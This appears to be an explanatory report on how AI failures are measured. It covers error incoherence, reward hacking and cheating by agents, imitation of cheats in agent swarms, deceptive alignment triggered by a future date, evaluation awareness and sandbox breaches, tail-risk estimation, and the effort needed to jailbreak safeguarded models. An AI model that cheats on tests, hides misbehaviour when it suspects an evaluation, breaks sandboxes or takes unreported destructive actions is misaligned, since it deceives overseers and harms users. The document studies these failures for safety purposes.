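The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent than a small model's on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent as a small model's or more so, though this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't show the rise in inconsistency on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

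The team also trained very small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at heading for the right place than at following a steady path to it.

In their blog summary, Hägele and colleagues say the results are evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AI systems pursuing a goal nobody trained them to pursue. Their example is an AI system that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

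### Does error incoherence measure what matters?

RobertM, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that the measure reveals little about goals. Error incoherence is the share of error that is random, so it can be close to 1 while a small but dangerous systematic part remains. For instance, a model might fail at random on one request in a thousand and always fail on one particular request that makes up a millionth of traffic. Its error incoherence would be 0.998, compared with 0.999 without that request, so the measure barely reflects the one failure that an attacker could cause at will.

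Sohl-Dickstein replied that high variance is still much better, because a model's unintended goals would then differ between copies and over time. This is a fair point about the typical failure, but it is less reassuring to someone who needs a worst-case guarantee, which depends on how large the systematic part of the error is and what triggers it.

RobertM also objected that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a bad propensity. A model that always gets the same chemistry question wrong has a high bias, but the cause may be a lack of knowledge. Sohl-Dickstein was unsure what the distinction meant and asked whether "intention" was the better word. The objection seems right for the exam questions and for the tiny models on the bowl-shaped surface. A falling bias in those cases shows that larger models are more competent, but it is little evidence of what a capable model would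 try to do.

The measure can also mislead in the other direction, because random behaviour may be part of a plan. Someone who plays rock, paper, scissors to win will choose at random, and a burglar may vary the route to avoid being recognised. An observer who recorded only their choices would see high variance, even though each has a single fixed goal.

RobertM also objected that the paper basically assumes away models that scheme against their developers. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. That is true if the model acts on its scheme during the measurement. But a schemer that recognises a test and behaves well in it would show only its unintentional mistakes, which could be as random as any other model's.

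RobertM said that as models got larger, their errors became more consistent or stayed the same in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, since greater intelligence went with less coherence in both the survey and the bowl-shaped surface experiment. But a survey of opinions and a toy problem are weak grounds for predicting how large language models fail, and the results for language models were mixed. Both sides accept the finding on length.

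*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) argues that the experiments don't settle the hot mess paper's conclusion, and *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues that "incoherence" covers several problems with different causes and fixes. The team accepted some of the criticism, revised the blog post, and renamed the measure from "incoherence" to "error incoherence" to make clear that it describes only how errors vary between runs.

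### Cheating is more patterned

Hägele and colleagues expect an important exception to their conclusion. They believe the training goals for their tasks roughly matched what people wanted, but they worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, systematic error will come to dominate as models improve. Reward hacking is the place to look for such error, because a model that learned to get a passing score by any available means could cheat wherever cheating works.

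The security startup Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) lists cheating rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

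Such large differences suggest that cheating depends heavily on how a developer builds and trains a model. They don't show directly whether a given model cheats in the same scenarios each time. An average of 0.8 percent could come from a single scenario in which the model cheats a fifth of the time, or from a small chance of cheating in each of the 25.

A high average cheating rate is more informative than a low one. If a model cheats in a share $r$ of all runs, its error incoherence is at most $1-r$, and it reaches that limit only if it cheats equally often in every scenario. For Gemini 3.8 Flash the limit is about 0.37, so at least about 63 percent of its error on this test counts as systematic. For GPT-6.2 Astra the limit is 0.992, so the systematic share could be as low as 0.8 percent.

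*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. It suggests that post-training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. In 72 percent of the episodes in which models cheated, their written reasoning included a rationale for the exploit, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving, which suggests these weren't accidental slips, since those don't usually come with a justification.

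### Narrow alignment training leaves gaps

Failures can also be concentrated in situations where alignment training didn't change the model's behaviour. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), also from Anthropic, had reported one example, in which training older Claude models on cases resembling a particular test improved their results on that test but not on separate audits.

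The effects of training are often narrow, but Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training carries over much further. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the two situations were very different.

Gaps like these make an average misleading even when the model isn't pursuing a goal. If training eliminates misbehaviour in 95 of 100 equally common kinds of situation and leaves it at 20 percent in the other five, the average rate is 1 percent, but a company whose work falls entirely within those five would see misbehaviour 20 percent of the time.

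### Do failures repeat across runs and copies?

Some mistakes repeat reliably. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs by several models on 200 questions. Models that took nearly the same steps each time were generally right more often, but on the hardest questions they were right less often. Of 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard question, the automatic scorer marked 52 wrong. About 30 percent of those 52 answers were correct but worded differently from the expected answer, which leaves around 36 real errors. Nothing suggests that these errors served a goal.

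The scoring problem also affects the Hot Mess results. If the answer key is wrong, a model that is right every time looks systematically wrong. Hägele and colleagues assume their data has no such errors. Models make few real mistakes on easy questions, so any errors in the key would account for a larger share of the apparent mistakes there and make them look more consistent than the real ones are.

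*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that some agents behave much the same way each time they run a given task but quite differently from one task to another. A habit tied to one kind of task could produce that pattern, but a lasting goal should lead to some consistency across tasks, at least in outcomes.

Copies of a model can also fail together because they influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too.

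Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from using it. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34 percent cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

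Vaid's results show that agents can fail together by imitating one another, even without a shared secret goal. They also mean that a cheating rate measured on agents working alone can greatly underestimate cheating among agents that see one another's work.

### How to tell the three apart

Testers can separate random failures from systematic ones by repeating a task, but repetition can't show whether a systematic failure serves a goal. To find that out, they have to change what the failure achieves or how the agent can achieve it.

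| What testers do | Random | Systematic without a goal | Goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same task | Failures vary | The same failure returns | The same outcome returns, perhaps by different routes |
| Remove the benefit of failing | No change | No change | Failures become rarer |
| Block the usual route | Little change | That failure stops | The agent tries another route |
| Offer the same benefit in a different task | Failures vary | Failure returns only if the trigger does | Failure follows the benefit |

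These predictions hold only if the agent notices the change. An agent that cheats to reach a goal may keep cheating if it doesn't realise that cheating no longer works, and its behaviour would then look like a habit.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) came close to testing what happens when a route is blocked. The study gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. Stricter instructions reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's own infrastructure. Agents seeking a pass by whatever route is left would be expected to shift in this way. But the infrastructure's share of the cheating could also rise because web searches fell, so an increase in the number of probes would be stronger evidence. The 1,518 runs amount to one for each combination of model, exercise and instructions,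 which is too few to show whether a model would cheat again on the same exercise.

Models may also not classify what they do as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five leading models tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated, and that when asked afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope of a test. The models' answers fit a learned habit and an excuse equally well, so a model's own account can't settle which it is.

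Overeagerness is the most common problem in the 3,607 public complaints about AI agents collected in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* (2026). An automatic classifier labelled 43.4 percent of the complaints as overeagerness, 17.2 percent as destructive actions and only 0.4 percent as hidden backdoors. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people can report only what they notice, so the collection would miss most of the sabotage that succeeded.

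A mixture of habit and pursuit of a passing score best explains the cheating in these studies. Pursuing a score is goal-directed, but the goal can end with the task, as it seemed to in the Hugging Face attack, where the agent stopped pursuing the break-in once it no longer helped. It would be evidence of a lasting goal if copies of a model that had never communicated brought about the same unwanted outcome in unrelated tasks and gave up some of their score to do it.

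## What can be guaranteed about a system that may choose when to fail?

A model with a lasting goal of its own could hide it by behaving well whenever it might get caught, so a clean test record guarantees very little about such a model. Suppose a model passes a million tests because it behaves badly only under a condition that never comes up in testing. By the rule of three, a million passes support an upper bound of three failures per million, but only for the mix of situations in the tests. The model could fail on 1 percent of real requests if the condition holds for 1 percent of them, and on every request if the condition one day holds everywhere.

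### A model that waits for 2032

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032. Until then it does exactly what its developers want, and afterwards it does something completely different. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment.

Testers could try to fake the date, for example by changing the dates on news articles they give the model. But a capable model may notice that the articles don't fit together. Testers in 2026 don't know who will be president in 2032, so their fake newspaper will probably name the wrong person, and the model may work out that it is being tested.

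Testers can't fake some of the conditions that a model might wait for before it fails. For example, a model might wait until it sees the answer to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve eventually. Testers who can't solve the puzzle can't write an input that contains the answer.

A deceptive model could even cause harm at random, on about one request in a billion, without waiting for a particular condition. A million tests would almost certainly miss it. The bound on the failure rate from testing would still be correct, but too high for a service with a billion requests a day.

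### Do current models know when they are in a test?

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In Anthropic's own assessment, reported in Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model was placed in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed test environment). It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, but said that the model's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

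In an extreme case, a model might recognise 96 percent of tests and behave perfectly in all of them. If it misbehaved in 3 percent of tests overall, it would be misbehaving in 75 percent of the tests it didn't recognise. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 is like this. The 96 percent and 3.1 percent figures come from different tests, and a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour.

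A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is, if it takes risks because it believes that nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, warn against excusing a model's behaviour for this reason. In their simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked people on the grounds that the targets were simulated, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

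Developers could measure the direction of the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how that awareness had changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because nobody can correct the 3.1 percent figure in either direction without such an estimate.

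### Three routes to better worst-case behaviour

Good average behaviour isn't enough for a system that could quickly cause irreversible damage, because even one failure on an unfamiliar input might be too many. Since preventing every mistake would be hopeless, a more realistic aim is to rule out one kind of failure, in which the system stays competent but works towards the wrong goal.

An agent that manages a company's purchases might order the wrong parts because it can't read an unusual invoice. Such failures come from confusion and don't systematically push events in any direction. The agent might instead notice that nobody is checking the accounts and start diverting money, using its full intelligence against the company. Competent failures like this are more dangerous, but they should also be less common, so there is more hope of eliminating them. The boundary isn't always sharp, because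 an agent that searches hard for a plan can turn a small error about what its owner wants into competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

One way to eliminate competent failures is adversarial training, in which people or other models search for inputs that cause a catastrophe and developers train the model not to fail on them. But each new failure may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the search finds the $N$th failure after a total of $2^N$ seconds. It would find 16 failures in a day and only 26 in a thousand days. The model will encounter far more situations in the real world than in any test, and some will cause failures that the search missed.

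Researchers can make the search easier by letting the adversary change the model's internal activity directly, so that it doesn't have to invent a convincing newspaper from 2032. These changes need limits, because an adversary with full control over the internals could make any model do anything. Researchers can also count it as a failure if the model merely reasons in a way that would lead to catastrophe in other circumstances.

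Another approach is verification, which means proving that no input in a stated set leads to a catastrophe. The proof requires an exact definition of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to write. A slow, trusted model could replace the definition by classifying each action as catastrophic or not, but verification might require running it far more often than training does. That many runs could be manageable if the property being proved is easy to satisfy, because developers could then train the system to satisfy it by a wide margin.

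Researchers can also look inside the model. Training improves only the parts of a network that affect its behavior on training data, so a part that never runs in training cannot become skilled. Competent sabotage in 2032 would therefore have to use skills that the model already exercises today. The check for the date probably also runs today and returns "no". If so, researchers could find it by studying how the model processes ordinary requests, without having to fake 2032.

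This argument is promising, but it doesn't provide a guarantee, because researchers can't be sure that their tools reveal every such check. Repeatedly training against what the tools find may also leave only the failures that people can't understand.

### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe without seeing one

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a less demanding goal. Testers would estimate how probable a catastrophe is on a very broad range of inputs, without having to find an input that causes one. In symbols, they want

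$$\Pr_{x \sim W}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the action the model takes on input $x$, and $C$ is a detector that returns 1 if the action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Testers design $W$, a wide distribution of inputs, while $D$ is the mix of inputs in real use.

Hilton proposes dealing with the fake newspaper problem by randomising whatever the testers don't know. Suppose the model uses four details, including the president's name, to detect whether it is really 2032, and testers can list 1,000 possibilities for each. If they fill in each detail at random, a newspaper has a one in $1{,}000^4 = 10^{12}$ chance of having all four right. A tester who tried a billion newspapers would have a 0.1 percent chance of including one that triggers the bad behaviour.

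A researcher who looks inside the model, though, might find four internal signals, one for each detail, and see that the model misbehaves when all four are active. If each signal is active for one newspaper in 1,000, multiplying the four frequencies gives an estimated probability of misbehaviour of $10^{-12}$. The researcher doesn't need to know which president's name activates the first signal. Developers could then change the model to lower the estimate, removing the behaviour without having seen it.

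A failure rate of one in a trillion may seem too small to care about. It matters because real use can make rare inputs much more common. Suppose no input is more than $K$ times as likely in real use as under the testers' distribution, so that $D(x) \le K\,W(x)$ for every $x$. Then

$$\sum_x D(x)\,C(M(x)) \;\le\; K \sum_x W(x)\,C(M(x)).$$

The left side is the real rate of catastrophe, and the sum on the right is the rate that testers estimate. If $K$ is a billion and the estimate is $10^{-12}$, the real rate is at most $10^9 \times 10^{-12} = 10^{-3}$, or one catastrophe per thousand requests. A service with millions of requests a day would need a far smaller estimate.

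How useful the bound is depends on $K$. When 2032 arrives, the right combination of details appears in nearly all newspapers instead of one in a trillion, so $K$ is at least a trillion and the bound is 1. That is correct, because the model then fails every time, but not useful. To guarantee a failure rate of at most one in a thousand with $K$ at a trillion, testers would need an estimate of $10^{-15}$ or less. An attacker who chooses the exact wording of a long request can make $K$ even larger. If each of 100 words had a one in ten chance under $W$, that request would have a probability of $10^{-100}$.

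The estimate could be useful even when it is too large to give a guarantee. The Alignment Research Center argues that rough estimates should be enough to tell a deceptive model from a benign one. Catastrophic actions are complex, so a benign model almost never takes one by chance, while a deceptive model sometimes takes one on purpose. Even a deceptive model that is extremely good at recognising tests will sometimes make a mistake, perhaps once in a trillion inputs. That is too rare for a search to find, but still far more frequent than catastrophes from a benign model.

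### Where the estimates could go wrong

Multiplying probabilities assumes that the signals are independent. The Alignment Research Center gives an example of how this assumption can fail. A network works out the answer to a complicated yes-or-no question twice and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. A method that models the network one layer at a time and can't follow the calculation would treat the answers as independent coin flips and estimate a 50 percent chance of a match. For this and other reasons, the group considers its own layer-by-layer method fundamentally flawed and presents it mainly as an illustration.

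The detector $C$ is also hard to build. If it is a weaker, trusted model, a stronger model may be capable of harmful actions that the detector will never recognise. False alarms are also a problem if harmless actions trigger the detector more often than a deceptive model makes a mistake, because the estimate then can't distinguish a deceptive model from one that isn't.

Even a wide distribution of test inputs doesn't include everything. If a model fails only when it sees the answer to a cryptographic puzzle, testers may not think to include such answers. Accurately estimating the probability of failure is also, in general, at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient solution. The Alignment Research Center hopes to overcome this by using all the information that went into training the model, since any information the model has about future opportunities to fail must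 have come from there. Nobody has shown that this approach works.

### What happened in the experiments

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. In place of a catastrophe, they used a harmless event that is easy to check, in which the model's top choice for the next token (a word or word fragment) is a particular target token. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words, fragments of Python code, or "She screamed:" followed by random capital letters. Each token in an input was drawn independently of the others.

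For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so even the most common targets would appear less than once on average in a plain random sample.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues applied to a model's replies and Wu and Hilton to its inputs. The simpler method raised the probability of individual tokens that pushed the model towards the target. The other started from one input and changed one token at a time, using a search technique that other researchers developed for finding jailbreaks. It can detect when the target depends on a combination of tokens, such as when it appears only if the last two tokens are the same.

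The main alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the model's internal activity just before it scores the possible next tokens. The method splits this activity into two parts for each input, then combines every first part with every second part, turning about 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. If one input's first part and another input's second part both strongly favour the target, their combination can produce it even though neither input does. The method can therefore give a positive estimate even if no sampled input produces the target, as long as the two parts are roughly independent. A simpler baseline fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

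Wu and Hilton scored each estimate $q$ against the true probability $p$ with the formula

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too low scores 6.7, and one that is ten times too high scores 1.4. The formula therefore penalises underestimates more heavily, which suits a safety test.

Both kinds of importance sampling did better on average than the decomposition method, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token, which is about the best that plain sampling could do. The token-by-token version of importance sampling did best on the smaller models and the search version did best on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Results varied considerably across distributions.

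Before scoring, Wu and Hilton helped every method by adjusting its estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Nobody would have those true values for a real catastrophe.

### How to read the result

The experiments are a setback for the Alignment Research Center's approach, because the method based on its ideas lost to a more conventional one. Hilton says methods that don't rely on the model's internals are currently ahead, but the decomposition method still clearly beat plain sampling. He also notes that the line between the two kinds of method is blurry. The decomposition method uses only the last layer, while importance sampling uses gradients, which researchers calculate by working back through the whole model.

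The setting also favoured importance sampling, which needs to find inputs that produce the target and often could in these small models. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes a case in which it couldn't. A hash function turns any text into a string of apparently random digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a chosen string. But the probability that a random text produces a chosen string of 256 binary digits is easy to estimate. Treating each digit as a coin flip gives about $2^{-256}$. The 2032 model is more like the hash function than like the models in the experiments, so the experiments don't show which method would work better on a deceptive model. No experiment has yet shown that methods based on internals can handle such a case in a realistic language model.

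Hilton and colleagues have since returned to simpler networks. They conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some method that reasons from the network's structure can do at least as well, if it is given the relevant structure. By October 2025 they had an algorithm that beat sampling on a one-layer network and thought they were close to one for several layers with random weights. Trained models will be much harder, because the algorithm would have to find the structure that training creates. Hidden triggers are difficult even in theory, since there may be no efficient way to tell whether a network contains one.

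### Measured behaviour or the worst case?

Until such methods work, developers have to decide how far to trust what they can measure. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* relies partly on measured behaviour and partly on what the company's models seem unable to do. It argues that these models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, as in the 2032 example, it claims only that the expected harm is low. It acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

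A deceptive model would have to do three difficult things at once: recognise almost every test, keep its plans out of its visible reasoning, and behave consistently across many copies. Current models are often inconsistent, and Hägele and colleagues found that many of the models' errors vary from run to run. Current models also misbehave in tests fairly often, which a careful schemer would avoid. Assuming the worst also has a practical drawback, because no behavioural test could disprove the assumption.

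The difficulty of coordinating is only partly reassuring, because copies of a model can fail together without communicating. If a million copies could read the date and shared a hidden condition based on it, they would all change their behaviour on the same day, without a plan or any messages to intercept.

How much a clean test record should reassure a developer depends on how likely a deceptive model is to give itself away during testing. Suppose the developer starts with a 1 percent suspicion that a model is deceptive, and a benign model would always pass the tests. If a deceptive model has a 99 percent chance of giving itself away, a clean record lowers the suspicion to about 0.01 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, the suspicion falls only to about 0.5 percent, and if the chance is zero, it stays at 1 percent however many tests the model passes. A clean record therefore becomes weaker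 evidence as models get better at recognising tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. There is no formula for converting a 3.1 percent rate in a sandbox into a probability of catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that such ratings ultimately depend on judgement, but tentatively agrees with the "low" rating for the newer model.

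Measured rates are the better guide to misbehaviour that is common enough to observe and mild enough to recover from, which on current evidence is most of what models do wrong. But they are poor evidence that a model would never use a rare opportunity to cause irreversible harm. It makes more sense to assume that the model would use it, unless there is contrary evidence that doesn't come from its behaviour in tests it can recognise.

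Researchers can get some of that evidence by changing what a model believes about its situation. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. If a model behaved equally well either way, its test results would be a better guide to its behaviour in real use. They still wouldn't show how it would behave in 2032, because a model that doesn't suspect a test can still tell that it isn't 2032 yet.

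## What does deliberate misuse demand of safeguards?

A safeguard stops deliberate misuse only if getting harmful help takes more effort than an attacker is able or willing to make. The share of harmful requests a model refuses is a poor measure of that effort, because someone who is refused can reword the request, learn from the reply, and post whatever works so others can copy it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how much average-case and worst-case measures can differ. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts about non-violent crime, GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers 99.3 percent of the time. But experts at AISI took only six hours to develop a jailbreak that drew forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. Besides covering different topics, the first result measures how the model responds to people who simply ask, while the second measures how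 it responds to people who keep trying.

Tests built from known jailbreaks are better, but they have a similar weakness. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker can design new prompts for Astra. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who tailored attacks to 12 recent defences and got past them more than 90 percent of the time. The original tests of those defences had reported almost no failures.

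### Universal jailbreaks

A single harmful answer usually does limited damage. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon needs many answers, and a non-expert can't tell which are wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks. It defines these as prompting approaches that reliably bypass safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and lead the system to reveal highly detailed, specific harmful information.

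A safeguard that often fails can still stop an attacker who needs help with many steps. In a process of $n$ steps, an attacker might have a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise get partial information. If partial information is useless, the chance of getting through every step is $0.6^n$, which is 0.6 percent for ten steps and about one in 27,000 for twenty. With a universal jailbreak that works 99 percent of the time, the chance for twenty steps is 82 percent. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, and an attacker may fill some gaps from textbooks, so the calculation probably overstates the protection a leaky safeguard provides.

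Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that monitor the main model's inputs and outputs and cut off a reply that looks harmful. Developers write plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content, have a language model generate examples of both, and train the classifiers on those examples. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic.

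*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later versions, including one that refuses far less often. The table counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer at least six of eight test questions in half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Answered all eight | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
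| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Judges request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Adds a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's widely quoted result from January 2026, that 1,736 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak, comes from the final version. The result is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. The attacks did produce one high-risk jailbreak. If the final version were exactly as easy to break as the previous generation, 198,000 independent attempts would still have had about a 12 percent chance of producing no more than one. That jailbreak got the model to answer most of the questions, so whether it counts as universal depends on how many answers the definition requires.

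Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the third version to answer all eight questions, but outside experts later found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. Many hours of failed attempts therefore can't rule out that a more skilled group will succeed.

An attacker who gets past a safeguard may end up with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one jailbreak and to 32 percent under another. A safeguard that allows only clumsy jailbreaks therefore still reduces the help an attacker gets, though a cleverer jailbreak may reduce accuracy less.

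### The work factor

Computer security specialists have long rated systems by their work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break them. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea to language models by counting arithmetic operations. Running a model with $N$ weights on $L$ tokens takes about

$$2NL$$

operations, so a 300-token reply from a model with 7 billion weights takes about 4.2 trillion. They add up the cost of the target model's replies, of any other model that helps write the attack, and of the model that judges whether it succeeded. They then plot the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average computation spent per request.

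In the paper's opening example, an attacker asks two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth try. A test that allows ten tries gives both an attack success rate of 100 percent. But if each try uses 5 trillion operations, the first model complies after 5 trillion and the second after 50 trillion, a tenfold difference that appears in the curves but not in the success rate.

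That difference may disappear once someone shares the wording that worked. A universal jailbreak is dangerous partly because reusing it takes so little effort, however hard it was to find.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten small open models with three kinds of attack. The table shows how many trillion operations it took, on average, for half of the harmful requests to succeed.

| Model | Ready-made templates | Rewriting by another model | Search using the weights |
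|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 21.2 | 31.3 | Never reached |
| The same, with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

Greater model size multiplied the cost of the most expensive attack by 20, but that of the cheapest by only 2.8. An attacker will use the cheapest, which still succeeded on 94 percent of requests to the larger Qwen2.5 model within ten tries. Extra safety training helped slightly against the two cheaper attacks but made the model more vulnerable to the third. It also protected some topics much better than others, and the cost of an attack differed about fivefold between harassment and cybercrime.

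Later training can also undo some earlier gains. For another model, Tulu 3, the compute needed for the template attack rose from 9.2 to 52.4 trillion operations after the first stage of post-training, then fell to 25.7 trillion by the last stage. A developer who tests only an early version could therefore overestimate the protection in the released one.

All these attacks need little computation in absolute terms. Based on the running times Ehghaghi and colleagues report, even the most compute-intensive attack took at most about three minutes per request on a single graphics processor, so none of these models would stop an attacker with a modest budget. The measure leaves out human skill, the attacker's time and the risk of losing an account, which matter more for a well-defended commercial system. The attacks weren't tailored to each model's defences, and tailored ones may need even less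 computation.

### How long do experts need?

For leading commercial systems, the usual measure is the time experts take to find a jailbreak.

| Date | System and domain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | Two leading systems released six months apart, biology | AISI found a universal jailbreak in 10 minutes for the earlier system and in over 7 hours for the later one |
| January 2026 | Anthropic's final classifiers, weapons of mass destruction | No jailbreak answered all eight questions in 1,736 combined hours |
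| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, cyber | AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, cyber | AISI found a jailbreak for single requests within hours |

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 documented the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours, and said the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A publicly known attack worked on the earlier system, while the later one required a new attack. AISI credits the improvement to extra layers of safeguards and the effort developers put into testing them. It found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack.

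Jailbreak times depend so much on the topic and the developer that they don't form a single trend. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies (2025) reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biology and about ten minutes for other harmful content, and called time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". The fall from seven hours to six between 2025 and April 2026 therefore doesn't show that safeguards got worse.

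Attackers have improved too. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's attack, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

Fable 5 is a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Anthropic expected the cyber safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It also said that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, according to HEAL Security, a cybersecurity news site. AISI found a jailbreak for single requests much sooner than Anthropic expected. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that AISI took days to extend the jailbreak to longer work by agents, which is closer to what Anthropic expected and matters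 more for a real cyberattack.

Attackers' combined hours and their average time to success can both mislead a defender, because only the fastest attacker has to succeed. Suppose each attacker would need 1,000 hours on average, with success equally likely in any hour. If 1,000 people attack independently at once, the first success comes after about one hour on average. A popular model can attract that many people on the day it is released.

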